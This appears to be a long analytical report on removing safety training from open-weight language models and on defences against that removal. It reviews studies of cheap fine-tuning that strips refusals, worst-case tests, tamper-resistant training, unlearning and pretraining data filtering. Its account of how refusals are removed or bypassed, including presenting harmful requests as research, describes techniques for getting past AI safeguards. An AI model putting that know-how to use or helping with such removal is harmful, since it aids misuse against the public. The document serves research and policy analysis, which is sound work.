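Removing the safeguards from a copy of a model leaves the original file unchanged. If a distressed teenager asks the original model about self-harm, its safety training works as well as it did before. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, so the copying argument applies mainly to deliberate misuse. Safety training can last as a protection against accidents, much as seat belts do, because most users have little to gain by removing it.

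Safeguards that can be removed may still reduce deliberate misuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares release policies mathematically. In its analysis, safeguards deter some opportunistic misusers, who rely on what is easy, but sophisticated adversaries remove the safeguards and lose nothing. Releasing a model with safeguards is then better than releasing it without them if the misuse they deter outweighs their drawbacks, including the friction they cause for people doing legitimate defensive work.

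In the main calculation, Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the protection defenders get from the model by 13%. On these assumptions, open release with removable safeguards is much better than open release with minimal restrictions. Commey also compared these two policies with controlled access and with a period of early access for selected defenders, using 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open release with removable safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, and open release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Commey chose. With wider ranges, open release with removable safeguards led controlled access only narrowly, coming out best in 33.4% of combinations compared with 32.3%.

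The 62% figure is the weak point in applying this result to a popular model, because opportunists don't need to remove the safeguards themselves if somebody has already posted a copy without them. Tse and colleagues make this point about ordinary users, who can download and run a model that a professional team has altered. How much safeguards deter opportunists therefore depends mostly on *c* and much less on *R*.

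If *c* is about $1, safeguards will deter few people who know that stripped models exist. But *c* can be much higher than the cost of a download, because users also have to find a stripped model and trust that whoever altered it has not damaged it or hidden something malicious in it. They also need hardware that can run it, which is expensive for the largest models. Hosting sites can make stripped models harder to find by removing them.

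### Copying also helps defenders

Safety methods, like stripped models, are non-rival. Once one team has worked out a better way to train refusals or test for dangerous abilities, every other developer can use it without repeating the research. Romer points out more generally that engineers in two countries gain nothing by solving the same problem twice. The second update to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that closed developers frequently adopt techniques and safety practices from open-weight models, and that advances in closed systems often inform open research.

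Published weights can speed up this work, because researchers can study a model's internals without asking its developer. Casper and colleagues cite the release of DeepSeek's R1, which made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. They want developers to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights, because other developers can learn only so much about a safeguard from the weights alone.

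A developer that copies a safety method avoids having to invent it, but still has to apply it to its own model. That takes staff and computing power each time, and may make the product less attractive. Protection therefore spreads one model at a time, and defenders need every relevant developer to make the effort. In contrast, one person can undo a popular open-weight model's protection against deliberate misuse. This asymmetry would shrink if safety methods took so little work, and affected the product's appeal so little, that developers had no reason to leave them out.

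Defenders can also use open-weight models, for example to find flaws in software before criminals do. How much a release helps them depends partly on how soon they would have obtained a comparable model anyway. In Commey's main calculation, sophisticated adversaries would take 1.05 years on average to get one by other means, and defenders would take 1.43 years. After one year without a release, the chance of still lacking such a model would be 39% for an adversary and 50% for a defender. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it therefore helps defenders more than adversaries.

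These waiting times are illustrative, and other values reverse the result. In one of Commey's counterexamples, where defenders find a substitute much more quickly, release adds 3.7 times as much to the adversary's expected capability as to the defender's. Opportunistic misusers usually have almost no other source, so they gain nearly the full benefit of a release in either case.

Access to a model protects people only if defenders use it. A volunteer who maintains obscure software may know its weaknesses better than any central security team, and an open-weight model could help that volunteer find and repair them. But producing possible attacks often takes less work than checking every repair, and the organisations that use the software still have to install the repaired version.

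## What it costs to remove safety training, and what the remover gains

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) reported cutting the refusal rate of a model with 70 billion weights to about 1%, using one GPU (graphics processing unit) and less than $200. By summer 2024, *Badllama 3* reported removing the safety training from a newer model of that size in 30 minutes, also on one GPU.

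The second result suggests that the $200 used in the previous section's arithmetic is a high estimate. A slightly slower run cost less than $2.50 in rented computing time. According to *Badllama 3*, removal took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. In May 2026 The Irish Times also reported that removal from Meta and Google models took minutes. But these figures cover only the successful run. The researchers' time and failed attempts would add far more than $2.50, and success with one Llama model doesn't prove that other models are as easy to alter.

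### How widely removal works

For years, models were hard to compare because each research team chose its own methods and measures of harm. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench*. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and had 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had tried to harden against tampering.

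The team altered each model in nine ways. Six were fine-tuning with harmful intent, two were fine-tuning for harmless purposes, and one interfered with the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing the weights. For each pairing of model and alteration, an automatic search made 40 attempts and kept the most harmful result, for a total of roughly 7,500 attempts.

An automated grader then gave each answer to a harmful request a score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean a model complied 80% of the time.

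The best feature of the design is its limit on lost ability. Hossain and colleagues counted an alteration only if the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning fell by no more than 10%, so a model that had answered 45% of the questions correctly still had to get at least 40.5%. The limit matters because a model that complies with every request but knows very little isn't much use to a criminal. When the team dropped it and simply maximised harmfulness, one Qwen model's score fell from 59% to 18%.

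Even with the limit, each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of alteration. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights had worst-case scores of 0.86 to 0.90. Their averages across all the malicious alterations were nearly as high, at 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker wouldn't need to choose the method very carefully.

Some of this harmfulness existed before anyone altered the models. Mistral's 7-billion-weight chat model scored 0.64 for harmfulness before alteration and 0.90 at worst afterwards, so it had relatively little protection to begin with.

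Some of the 21 models were base models, which have had no post-training. If safety training made a model harder to corrupt, safety-trained models should end up less harmful than base models after the same treatment. Qwen's safety-trained models did, but only slightly. Its 4-billion-weight model reached 0.85 at worst, compared with 0.89 for the base version. Llama's chat models ended up more harmful than their base versions, apparently because post-training had also taught them to write better answers.

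Harmless fine-tuning also raised the harm scores, with little loss of ability. For the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model, the average score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious alteration. The 0.35 is probably higher than an ordinary company would produce by accident, since it comes from the most harmful of 40 attempts. Still, a company that customises a model should retest its refusals before releasing it to the public.

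Nearly all of these models are small, while the open-weight models that people worry about most are large. Hossain and colleagues ran a few preliminary tests on larger models. After one kind of malicious fine-tuning, a Llama model with 70 billion weights scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-weight counterpart, and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the smaller version. After a second kind, the larger Qwen model scored 0.88 and the smaller one 0.89.

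Evidence from still larger models is more limited but consistent with this. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues removed the safety training from a Llama model with 405 billion weights. Adam Hadley, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy West Point, cites a demonstration on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, but adds that removal becomes harder and less predictable as models grow. Large models also need expensive hardware to run, but they need it with or without their safety training.

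### Why so little effort is enough

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so an answer that opens with a refusal will usually go on refusing. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training relies heavily on this. The training mainly changes which tokens the model is likely to choose at the beginning of an answer, and affects the rest much less. In one experiment, making a base model more likely to open with a refusal made it about as safe as a model with full safety training.

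The change that removes safety training is also small compared with the whole network. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites research in which refusals depended on only a small fraction of a model's processing units, so undoing them takes only a small change. In *Badllama 3*, the change fitted into a file of less than 100 megabytes. Even the smaller of its two Llama models, with 8 billion weights, normally takes up about 16 gigabytes, so the change was less than 1% of the model's size.

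A model's knowledge is much harder to remove than its refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measured how sensitive a model's refusals and its answers to science questions were to changes in its weights. The refusals' sensitivity was more concentrated in a few patterns of change, which makes refusals easier to disrupt without affecting much else. When harmless fine-tuning weakened the refusals, a general loss of knowledge didn't explain this well.

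Another explanation is that pre-training uses vastly more data than safety training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes a theory in which every set of training data exerts a pull on the model, proportional to the size of the data set multiplied by a measure of how far further training shifts the model's behaviour away from that data. On this theory, pre-training exerts a far stronger pull than safety training, so a model resists safety training at first and then drifts back towards its earlier behaviour when somebody fine-tunes it for another purpose.

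Researchers have located refusals in particular parts of particular models, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that this doesn't show that safety as a whole is an added filter. Other habits, such as honesty, may go deeper. But a person who wants help with a crime mainly needs the model to stop refusing, and the evidence shows that refusals are shallow.

### What a stripped model can do

Removing refusals is worth the effort only if the model contains useful information that it would otherwise not provide. Dombrowski and colleagues measured knowledge and compliance separately. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover subjects relevant to weapons. They read the answer from the probabilities the model gave to each option, so a refusal couldn't be mistaken for a lack of knowledge. To measure compliance, they counted how often the model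 complied with openly dangerous requests.

Multiplying a model's rate of compliance with dangerous requests by its level of knowledge gives a rough score for what a person could get out of it. The "safety gap" is the difference between this score before and after safety training is removed. Most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests before removal and as many as 95% afterwards, while their knowledge hardly changed.

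The gap grew with the size of the model. Refusals kept the original score below 0.05 for most of the Llama models. The exception was the 70-billion-weight model, which complied more often even before removal. Larger models know more, so removing their refusals generally exposes more knowledge. The table shows the arithmetic for the smallest and largest Llama models, assuming for simplicity that compliance rises from 5% to 95% in both. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing would still get about 25% right. The table corrects for this, which Dombrowski and colleagues did not do.

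| Llama model | Correct answers on biology | Knowledge after allowing for guessing | Safety gap | Safety gap after allowing for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 55% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 405 billion weights | 85% | 80% | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The larger model's gap is about one and a half times the smaller one's without the correction, and twice as large with it. Both versions probably overstate the danger, because a model that does well on harmless biology questions may do worse on dangerous ones. Dombrowski and colleagues tested only two model families, Llama and Qwen, though the gap grew with size in both.

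A developer that tests only the model it is about to release will miss this gap. Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign in 2025 that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats such tests as necessary for any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model.

Removing safety training can also make a model less capable. One of the two removal methods in Dombrowski and colleagues' study made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, according to an AI judge, although larger models lost less. The other method caused almost no loss. Lermen and colleagues had likewise found that models kept their ability on two general tests after their safety training was removed. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), which studied closed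 models, found that bypassing refusals with clever prompts also reduces ability less in stronger models. Developers therefore can't rely on removal to damage a model, because attackers may use a method that preserves its abilities.

### A well-funded attacker

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested what a richer and more skilled attacker could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker who had a computing budget of at least a million dollars but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods to remove the model's refusals and then to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general ability.

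The attacker would gain a lot in biology. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused. The altered model did better than human experts, who scored about 20%. Most of the overall improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and letting the model use a web browser. The altered model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

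The attacker would gain almost no hacking ability. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Extra training improved its results by less than the margin of error. The model solved nothing in simulated computer networks without hints. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly and dropping promising approaches too soon, which have little to do with hacking itself.

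The hacking result is now out of date. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing bodies assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights became public. CTC Sentinel reports that it reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, versus step 28.5 for the best American closed models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits for software flaws. An attacker would again have few refusals to remove, but this time because a much more capable model already assists with hacking.

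Developers of major open-weight models rarely try to strip their own safeguards and publish the results. Hadley wrote that he knew of no case, but OpenAI did this in its gpt-oss study.

### From compliance to harm

When a model answers a harmful request, harm doesn't necessarily follow, because the answer may be wrong, or the person asking may already know it or never act on it. Tech Against Terrorism tried to account for at least the first two possibilities in a pilot study that its executive director, Hadley, published in 2026.

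The pilot graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, of which 23 were open-weight. The prompts covered 26 of the 152 ways of misusing AI for terrorism that the organisation had listed. Each model got one attempt at each prompt, with no follow-up or jailbreak. Two of the models were stripped versions that anyone could download from mainstream sites, and they complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. With about 90 responses per model, the two differ by only around ten answers.

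It is less clear how much the stripping itself contributed, because many ordinary models also did badly. Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% began with a refusal or warning but then gave the content anyway. If every model received the same number of prompts, the 25 unstripped models fully refused about 61% of the time.

A user could also get past many refusals by lying about their purpose. Models complied with 17% of requests when the prompt included a harmful purpose, and with 42% when the same requests were presented as research. Removing safety training is therefore less useful to someone willing to lie than to someone who states their purpose openly.

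The gain from removing safety training also depends on the subject. Models refused about 80% of prompts about explosives, so a stripped model offers much more help on that subject. They already complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations, so removing safety training adds much less there.

According to CTC Sentinel, the testers checked whether the answers were useful by comparing them with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time. They then graded how much the model's answer added. About a third of responses gave meaningful help beyond the search results. On weapons of mass destruction and explosives, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went beyond publicly available information, and nine produced technically accurate instructions. This is better evidence than compliance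 alone, but it still measures only what a model wrote. An attacker would also need materials, skill and the will to carry out the attack.

Few real cases of AI-assisted plots or attacks provide much evidence about models stripped of their safety training. CTC Sentinel says that Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI served as an operational assistant. The count covers at least 11 AI tools, but it doesn't show that any of the attackers used a stripped model or that the attacks would have failed without AI.

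The clearest documented harm from altered open-weight models comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that modified image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In this case, the model's output is itself the harm. Someone who asks a text model for help with a weapon or a cyberattack still has to act on the answer, so the evidence from image generators doesn't carry over directly to text models.

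Sceptics argue that terrorists prefer cheap, simple, familiar technology, and that AI will make them somewhat more efficient without transforming what they do. Hadley agrees with most of this but draws the opposite conclusion. A stripped model on a private computer is cheap and simple, and no company can monitor its user or close the account. That is a good reason to expect terrorists to try stripped models, though it isn't evidence that many have.

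### Added risk, and added to what

Even a dangerous answer may make little difference if the person could easily have got it elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that the question should be how much an open-weight model adds to the risk already posed by closed models and older technology such as web search, which they call marginal risk. They found that the evidence for it was weak in several areas of misuse, and suggested that researchers had disagreed because their studies covered different parts of the problem.

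*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises a six-step method for assessing the risk added by releasing an open model. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk without open models, and examines existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence of the risk the release adds, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties. TamperBench covers only a small part of this assessment. It shows that people can remove refusals from a wide range of models, but does not compare what they can do with those models to what they could do without them.

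According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration similarly concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency did recommend that the government prepare to monitor them and to act as they became more capable.

OpenAI's gpt-oss study compared the altered model with existing models and found a small marginal risk. The altered model was weaker overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" danger threshold. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the released gpt-oss. In outside tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the altered model scored about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek's R1 and about the same as o3.

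OpenAI hoped to release the model it was testing, so its findings call for some caution. But Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss extra training in dangerous subjects and did not do the same for the rival open-weight models. With equal training, the rivals would probably have done better, and the added risk from gpt-oss would have looked even smaller.

Tech Against Terrorism's pilot found that models often gave substantially more help than a web search. This finding and OpenAI's can both be true because the two studies used different baselines. OpenAI mainly examined what one more open-weight model added to those already available, while Tech Against Terrorism examined what a model added to a search engine. AI models as a group may add a great deal to what a search engine offers, even if each new model adds little to the others.

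The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer about to publish one model can reasonably ask what difference it will make given the other models available. A government setting policy on open-weight models in general can't assume those other models will exist anyway, because its policy will help determine how many there are.

Comparing each model only with its predecessors also allows the total danger to grow gradually. Suppose a developer may publish any model that adds no more than 5% to the danger from the best open-weight model available. If 20 successive releases each added the full 5%, all would pass this test, but the danger would be about 2.7 times as great. Tse and colleagues warn about this kind of compounding and want developers to review their release thresholds periodically.

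Their own framework partly has this problem. It recommends the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter checks for models well below them. Since closed models keep improving, a model that would have needed the strictest tests one year could qualify for the lighter ones two years later without being any less dangerous. The framework limits this with fixed red lines. Crossing one suspends a release, however capable competing models are.

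The marginal comparison favoured releasing Wallace and colleagues' own model, but they also advise developers to consider absolute risk. They expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach OpenAI's "High" danger level if AI kept improving at a similar pace.

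## Safeguards designed to survive changes to the weights

Since refusals are easy to remove, researchers have tried to build protections that survive further training. Some make a finished model harder to alter or try to erase its dangerous knowledge. Others change the original training so that the model never acquires that knowledge, which has worked much better so far. Casper and colleagues don't expect any such protection to be permanent. Enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

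### Training a model to resist alteration

Tamper-resistant training rewards a model for behaving well after someone has tried to corrupt it, whereas ordinary safety training only rewards good behaviour in the model as it is. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack by altering a temporary copy of the model, then measures how harmful the copy has become. The training algorithm adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated attack does less damage. It also penalises any loss of ordinary ability, because otherwise it could prevent harm by making the model useless.

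The developer looks for weights *w* that minimize the average of *H*(*A*(*w*)) + *kL*(*w*) over many simulated attacks *A*. *H* is the model's harmfulness after the attack, *L* is the ordinary ability it has lost, and *k* is how much the developer values that ability. The weak point is the set of simulated attacks, because a real attacker can use a method that the developer never simulated, or attack for longer than the simulations did. Casper and colleagues note that the existing methods each train against only a narrow class of attacks.

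Developers of these defences often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones withstand only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, according to Casper and colleagues. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually based on a batch of examples. With 16 examples in a batch, 300 steps would use 4,800 examples, so the results may seem to disagree partly because they are reported in different units. But many defences failed within dozens of steps, and those that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

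TamperBench shows how severe that damage can be. Of the five hardened Llama models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the most resistant came from the inventors of the TAR method. Its worst-case harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. But even before anyone attacked it, it scored only about 0.18 on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 8 of the 27 lost percentage points came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

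Few developers would accept that trade. The harmfulness score may understate what TAR achieved, since a model that gets so many ordinary questions wrong probably gives poor criminal advice too. But a developer who wanted a less knowledgeable model could have trained a smaller one for less money.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to three models with about 8 billion weights each. On the two post-trained models, four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two others reduced the Llama models' general scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet the attacked models still scored at least 0.70 for harmfulness. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

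The defences did better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defence called Booster cut one Qwen model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07, though it helped a Llama base model much less. Such a defence could help a company whose fine-tuning data accidentally contains a little harmful material. But a deliberate attacker has no reason to keep the harmful share that low, and even the tuned defences left harmfulness at 0.82 or more against the full-strength attack.

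### Why unlearning often hides knowledge

After training, unlearning methods try to remove the dangerous knowledge that hardened refusals leave in the model. In circuit breaking, one of the best-tested methods, the developer trains the model on both harmless and dangerous text. The model learns to keep its usual internal activity on the harmless text and to replace its former activity on the dangerous text with unrelated activity. As a result, it answers questions about the dangerous subject badly.

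A model can answer a question wrongly and still have the knowledge in its weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took models treated with circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, and the protection quickly failed. The text couldn't have taught the models about those threats, so the knowledge must already have been in the weights. Tse and colleagues cite research in which as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods.

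This is probably because training changes a model only as much as necessary. Blocking access to a piece of knowledge improves the unlearning score as much as destroying the knowledge would, and takes a smaller change to the weights. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes the result of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on malicious data: one whose sensitive knowledge had been hidden by an unlearning method called MaxEnt, and one trained without the sensitive data. The MaxEnt model recovered the knowledge nearly to the level of a model trained on everything. The model trained without the sensitive data was much more resistant to learning it.

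### Leaving the knowledge out

If the training data was filtered well, the model has no hidden knowledge of the subject to uncover, so anyone trying to remove the safeguard has to teach it the subject. This makes the effort of removing the safeguard much closer to the effort of acquiring the knowledge.

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They left the text unfiltered for one model and filtered out material related to biological threats for the others. They first searched the documents for terms on a list that another AI model had compiled, and kept the roughly 92% that contained fewer than two of these terms. The strictest filter discarded all the rest. A milder version, used in the final phase of training, sent the rest to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. The filtering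 used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

Like Dombrowski and colleagues, the researchers tested knowledge with harmless biology questions. Always picking the longest answer got 46% right on the original multiple-choice test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and wrote a second test in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test, and showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

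The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge, so a hospital or software company that adapts a filtered model is unlikely to bring it back by accident, whereas the same kind of adaptation may weaken safety training.

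Ten thousand steps is still a small amount of training. The 300 million tokens amount to about 0.05% of the model's original training data, and the attack took roughly 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. At $4 an hour per GPU, renting them would cost about $136. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 10,000 steps can probably run 20,000.

They expect finding good training material to be the harder part. The collection they used for the attack contains 24,453 documents and is part of a project that cost more than $200,000, including its tests. Material that teaches someone to build a weapon would probably require rarer expertise. But nobody has yet measured how much effort such a collection takes for a given gain in dangerous ability.

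Copying would make even this cost small per person. If one group spent $200,000 restoring a model's knowledge and shared the result with 10,000 people, the cost would be $20 each. Filtering therefore protects mainly by reducing the number of people who could restore the knowledge themselves.

### Information supplied in the prompt

A model without dangerous knowledge can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the model was fine-tuned and also given the summary.

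O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could also read it without a model's help. That is fair for a single fact in a single paper, but a harder task may require someone to know which papers matter, notice their mistakes and combine them. Casper and colleagues observe that human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do, and expect that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful to a criminal than an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

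*Deep Ignorance* has other limitations that make it risky to generalise too far. Its models were weaker than other open-weight models of their size, handled only text, and weren't trained as chatbots. Multiple-choice questions also can't measure whether someone could use the models to carry out a biological attack. A cleverer attack on the safeguards might have recovered more dangerous knowledge, so the models may be less safe than the results suggest.

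Filtering has had less effect elsewhere. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of Anthropic models. This reduced the models' advantage over random guessing on a test of harmful abilities by 33%. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI found one form of filtering ineffective for gpt-oss, and suspect that the details of filtering matter a great deal. But developers seldom publish how much they filtered or how.

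### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion weights according to its Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. Before releasing it, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the simulated tasks on which the model practised, but kept general coding. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November.

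On Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, while a similar version trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two more results from the same test.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
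| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. They also moved it from above DeepSeek's model to below it, which supports Moonshot's argument that it didn't push the frontier forward. But the released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, so it is still a far better tool for a user who wants help with hacking.

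Two features of the project probably limited the effect. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on top of Kimi K3, which already had some hacking ability, so the new cuts couldn't produce a model that had never learned to hack. Hacking also draws heavily on ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive cybersecurity as an example of abilities so closely connected that filtering may not separate them.

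Moonshot has published no test of whether fine-tuning restores the missing skill. The *Deep Ignorance* result doesn't settle this, because those models lacked most of a specialised body of knowledge, whereas K3.1 Pro programs very well and already solves four-fifths of the tasks, so fine-tuning would have much less to teach it. Until Moonshot or an outside tester tries it, the 81% shows how the model behaves as released but is only weak evidence of how durable the reduction is.

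### Modules withheld at release

Filtering takes knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers and security teams. Roland and colleagues propose an alternative, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), which stores knowledge of each sensitive subject in a removable part of the model. For each subject, GRAM adds a small group of processing units to every layer. When the model trains on virology, GRAM mainly updates the virology units and sometimes freezes the general weights. Deleting those units leaves a model that predicts virology text about as badly as one that never trained on it.

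In their most realistic experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. With the modules deleted, it resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as a model trained on filtered data. Because each of the four modules can be kept or deleted, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model, which would take 16 runs with filtering. When half of the data had no labels, deleting a GRAM module removed more of the sensitive knowledge than filtering did, because the model still stored what it learned from unlabelled virology text mainly in the virology module.

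A developer could publish such a model without its virology module and offer the complete version to approved laboratories through its own service. This would weaken one of the main commercial objections to filtering, since the developer could still sell the withheld ability. But the module would itself be a file, and if it leaked, anyone with the published weights could probably recombine the two.

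GRAM is still far from protecting a leading model. Roland and colleagues tested it on models with at most 5 billion weights, and they measured how well the models predicted text, which is only loosely related to what someone could do with them. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in any Claude model. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly.

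### Cheaper computing and AI agents

Suppose a future safeguard did cost $100,000 of computing to remove. A released file stays the same while computing becomes cheaper, so the cost of removal would fall every year. If it falls by a factor of *g* each year, it will be 100,000/*g*^*t* dollars after *t* years. Making the safeguard ten times as expensive to remove adds log 10/log *g* years before a given budget is enough. The rates in the table are illustrative.

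| Annual fall in cost (*g*) | Cost of removal after 3 years | Cost after 5 years | Time gained by a tenfold stronger safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | $36,000 | $19,000 | 6.8 years |
| 2 times | $12,500 | $3,100 | 3.3 years |
| 4 times | $1,600 | $98 | 1.7 years |

The cost of training a comparable model without safeguards also limits what any safeguard in the weights can achieve, since nobody would pay more than that to remove it. That cost falls as hardware gets cheaper and developers find more efficient ways to train, so even a perfect safeguard would matter less over time.

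Expertise is also becoming less of a barrier, because each generation of AI agents can supply more of the engineering skill needed to fine-tune a large model well. Someone who could not have run the *Deep Ignorance* attack alone may soon need only to describe the goal to an agent willing to help. Agents could also make it easier to find and organise training material, the difficulty that O'Brien and colleagues most hope will hold attackers back.

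One reply is that filtering seems to work better on larger models, so safeguards could grow stronger as models do. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens of medical text from the training data rather than whole documents. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered model did as poorly on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, and the effect grew steadily with model size. Roland and colleagues found a similar trend up to 5 billion weights, and their larger filtered models also recovered less of the missing ability when fine-tuned.

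This is encouraging, but both comparisons are with an unfiltered model of the same size. In absolute terms, Roland and colleagues' larger models were still better at the forgotten subjects than their smaller ones. A criminal cares about what the model can do, much more than about how it compares with an unfiltered one. The trend would also have to continue for models hundreds of times larger than any in these experiments.

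A stronger reply is that dangerous knowledge doesn't become easier to obtain as fast as computing becomes cheaper. Some of it comes from years of laboratory work, and the people who have it may never write it down. If the material filtered out of the training data is scarce, an attacker with unlimited GPUs could still have nothing suitable to train on. This makes the case for filtering stronger in fields such as virology than in cybersecurity, where much useful material is public and a model can learn by practising on software.

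A temporary barrier can be worth building if people use the time well. Three years might be enough to repair vulnerable software or improve checks on orders for synthetic DNA. But the developer has to choose the safeguard before release, without knowing how quickly removal will get cheaper or whether anyone will build those defences. If the developer is too optimistic, it can protect its next model better, but the old one will still be available to download.

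## The hardware needed to run large models as a barrier

Anyone can copy a released model's weights, but the largest models run well only on expensive, specialised machines, and a second server costs about as much as the first. Physical capital might therefore still limit what people do with a model after removing its safeguards, even if no defence built into the weights lasts.

In the earlier formula for the cost per user, *R*/*n* + *c*, expensive hardware raises *c*, the cost of getting a copy to run. Copying the file does not reduce *c*.

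### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues in detail for governing AI through its hardware. It contrasts compute with data, algorithms and trained models, which people can share so easily that governments struggle to control them.

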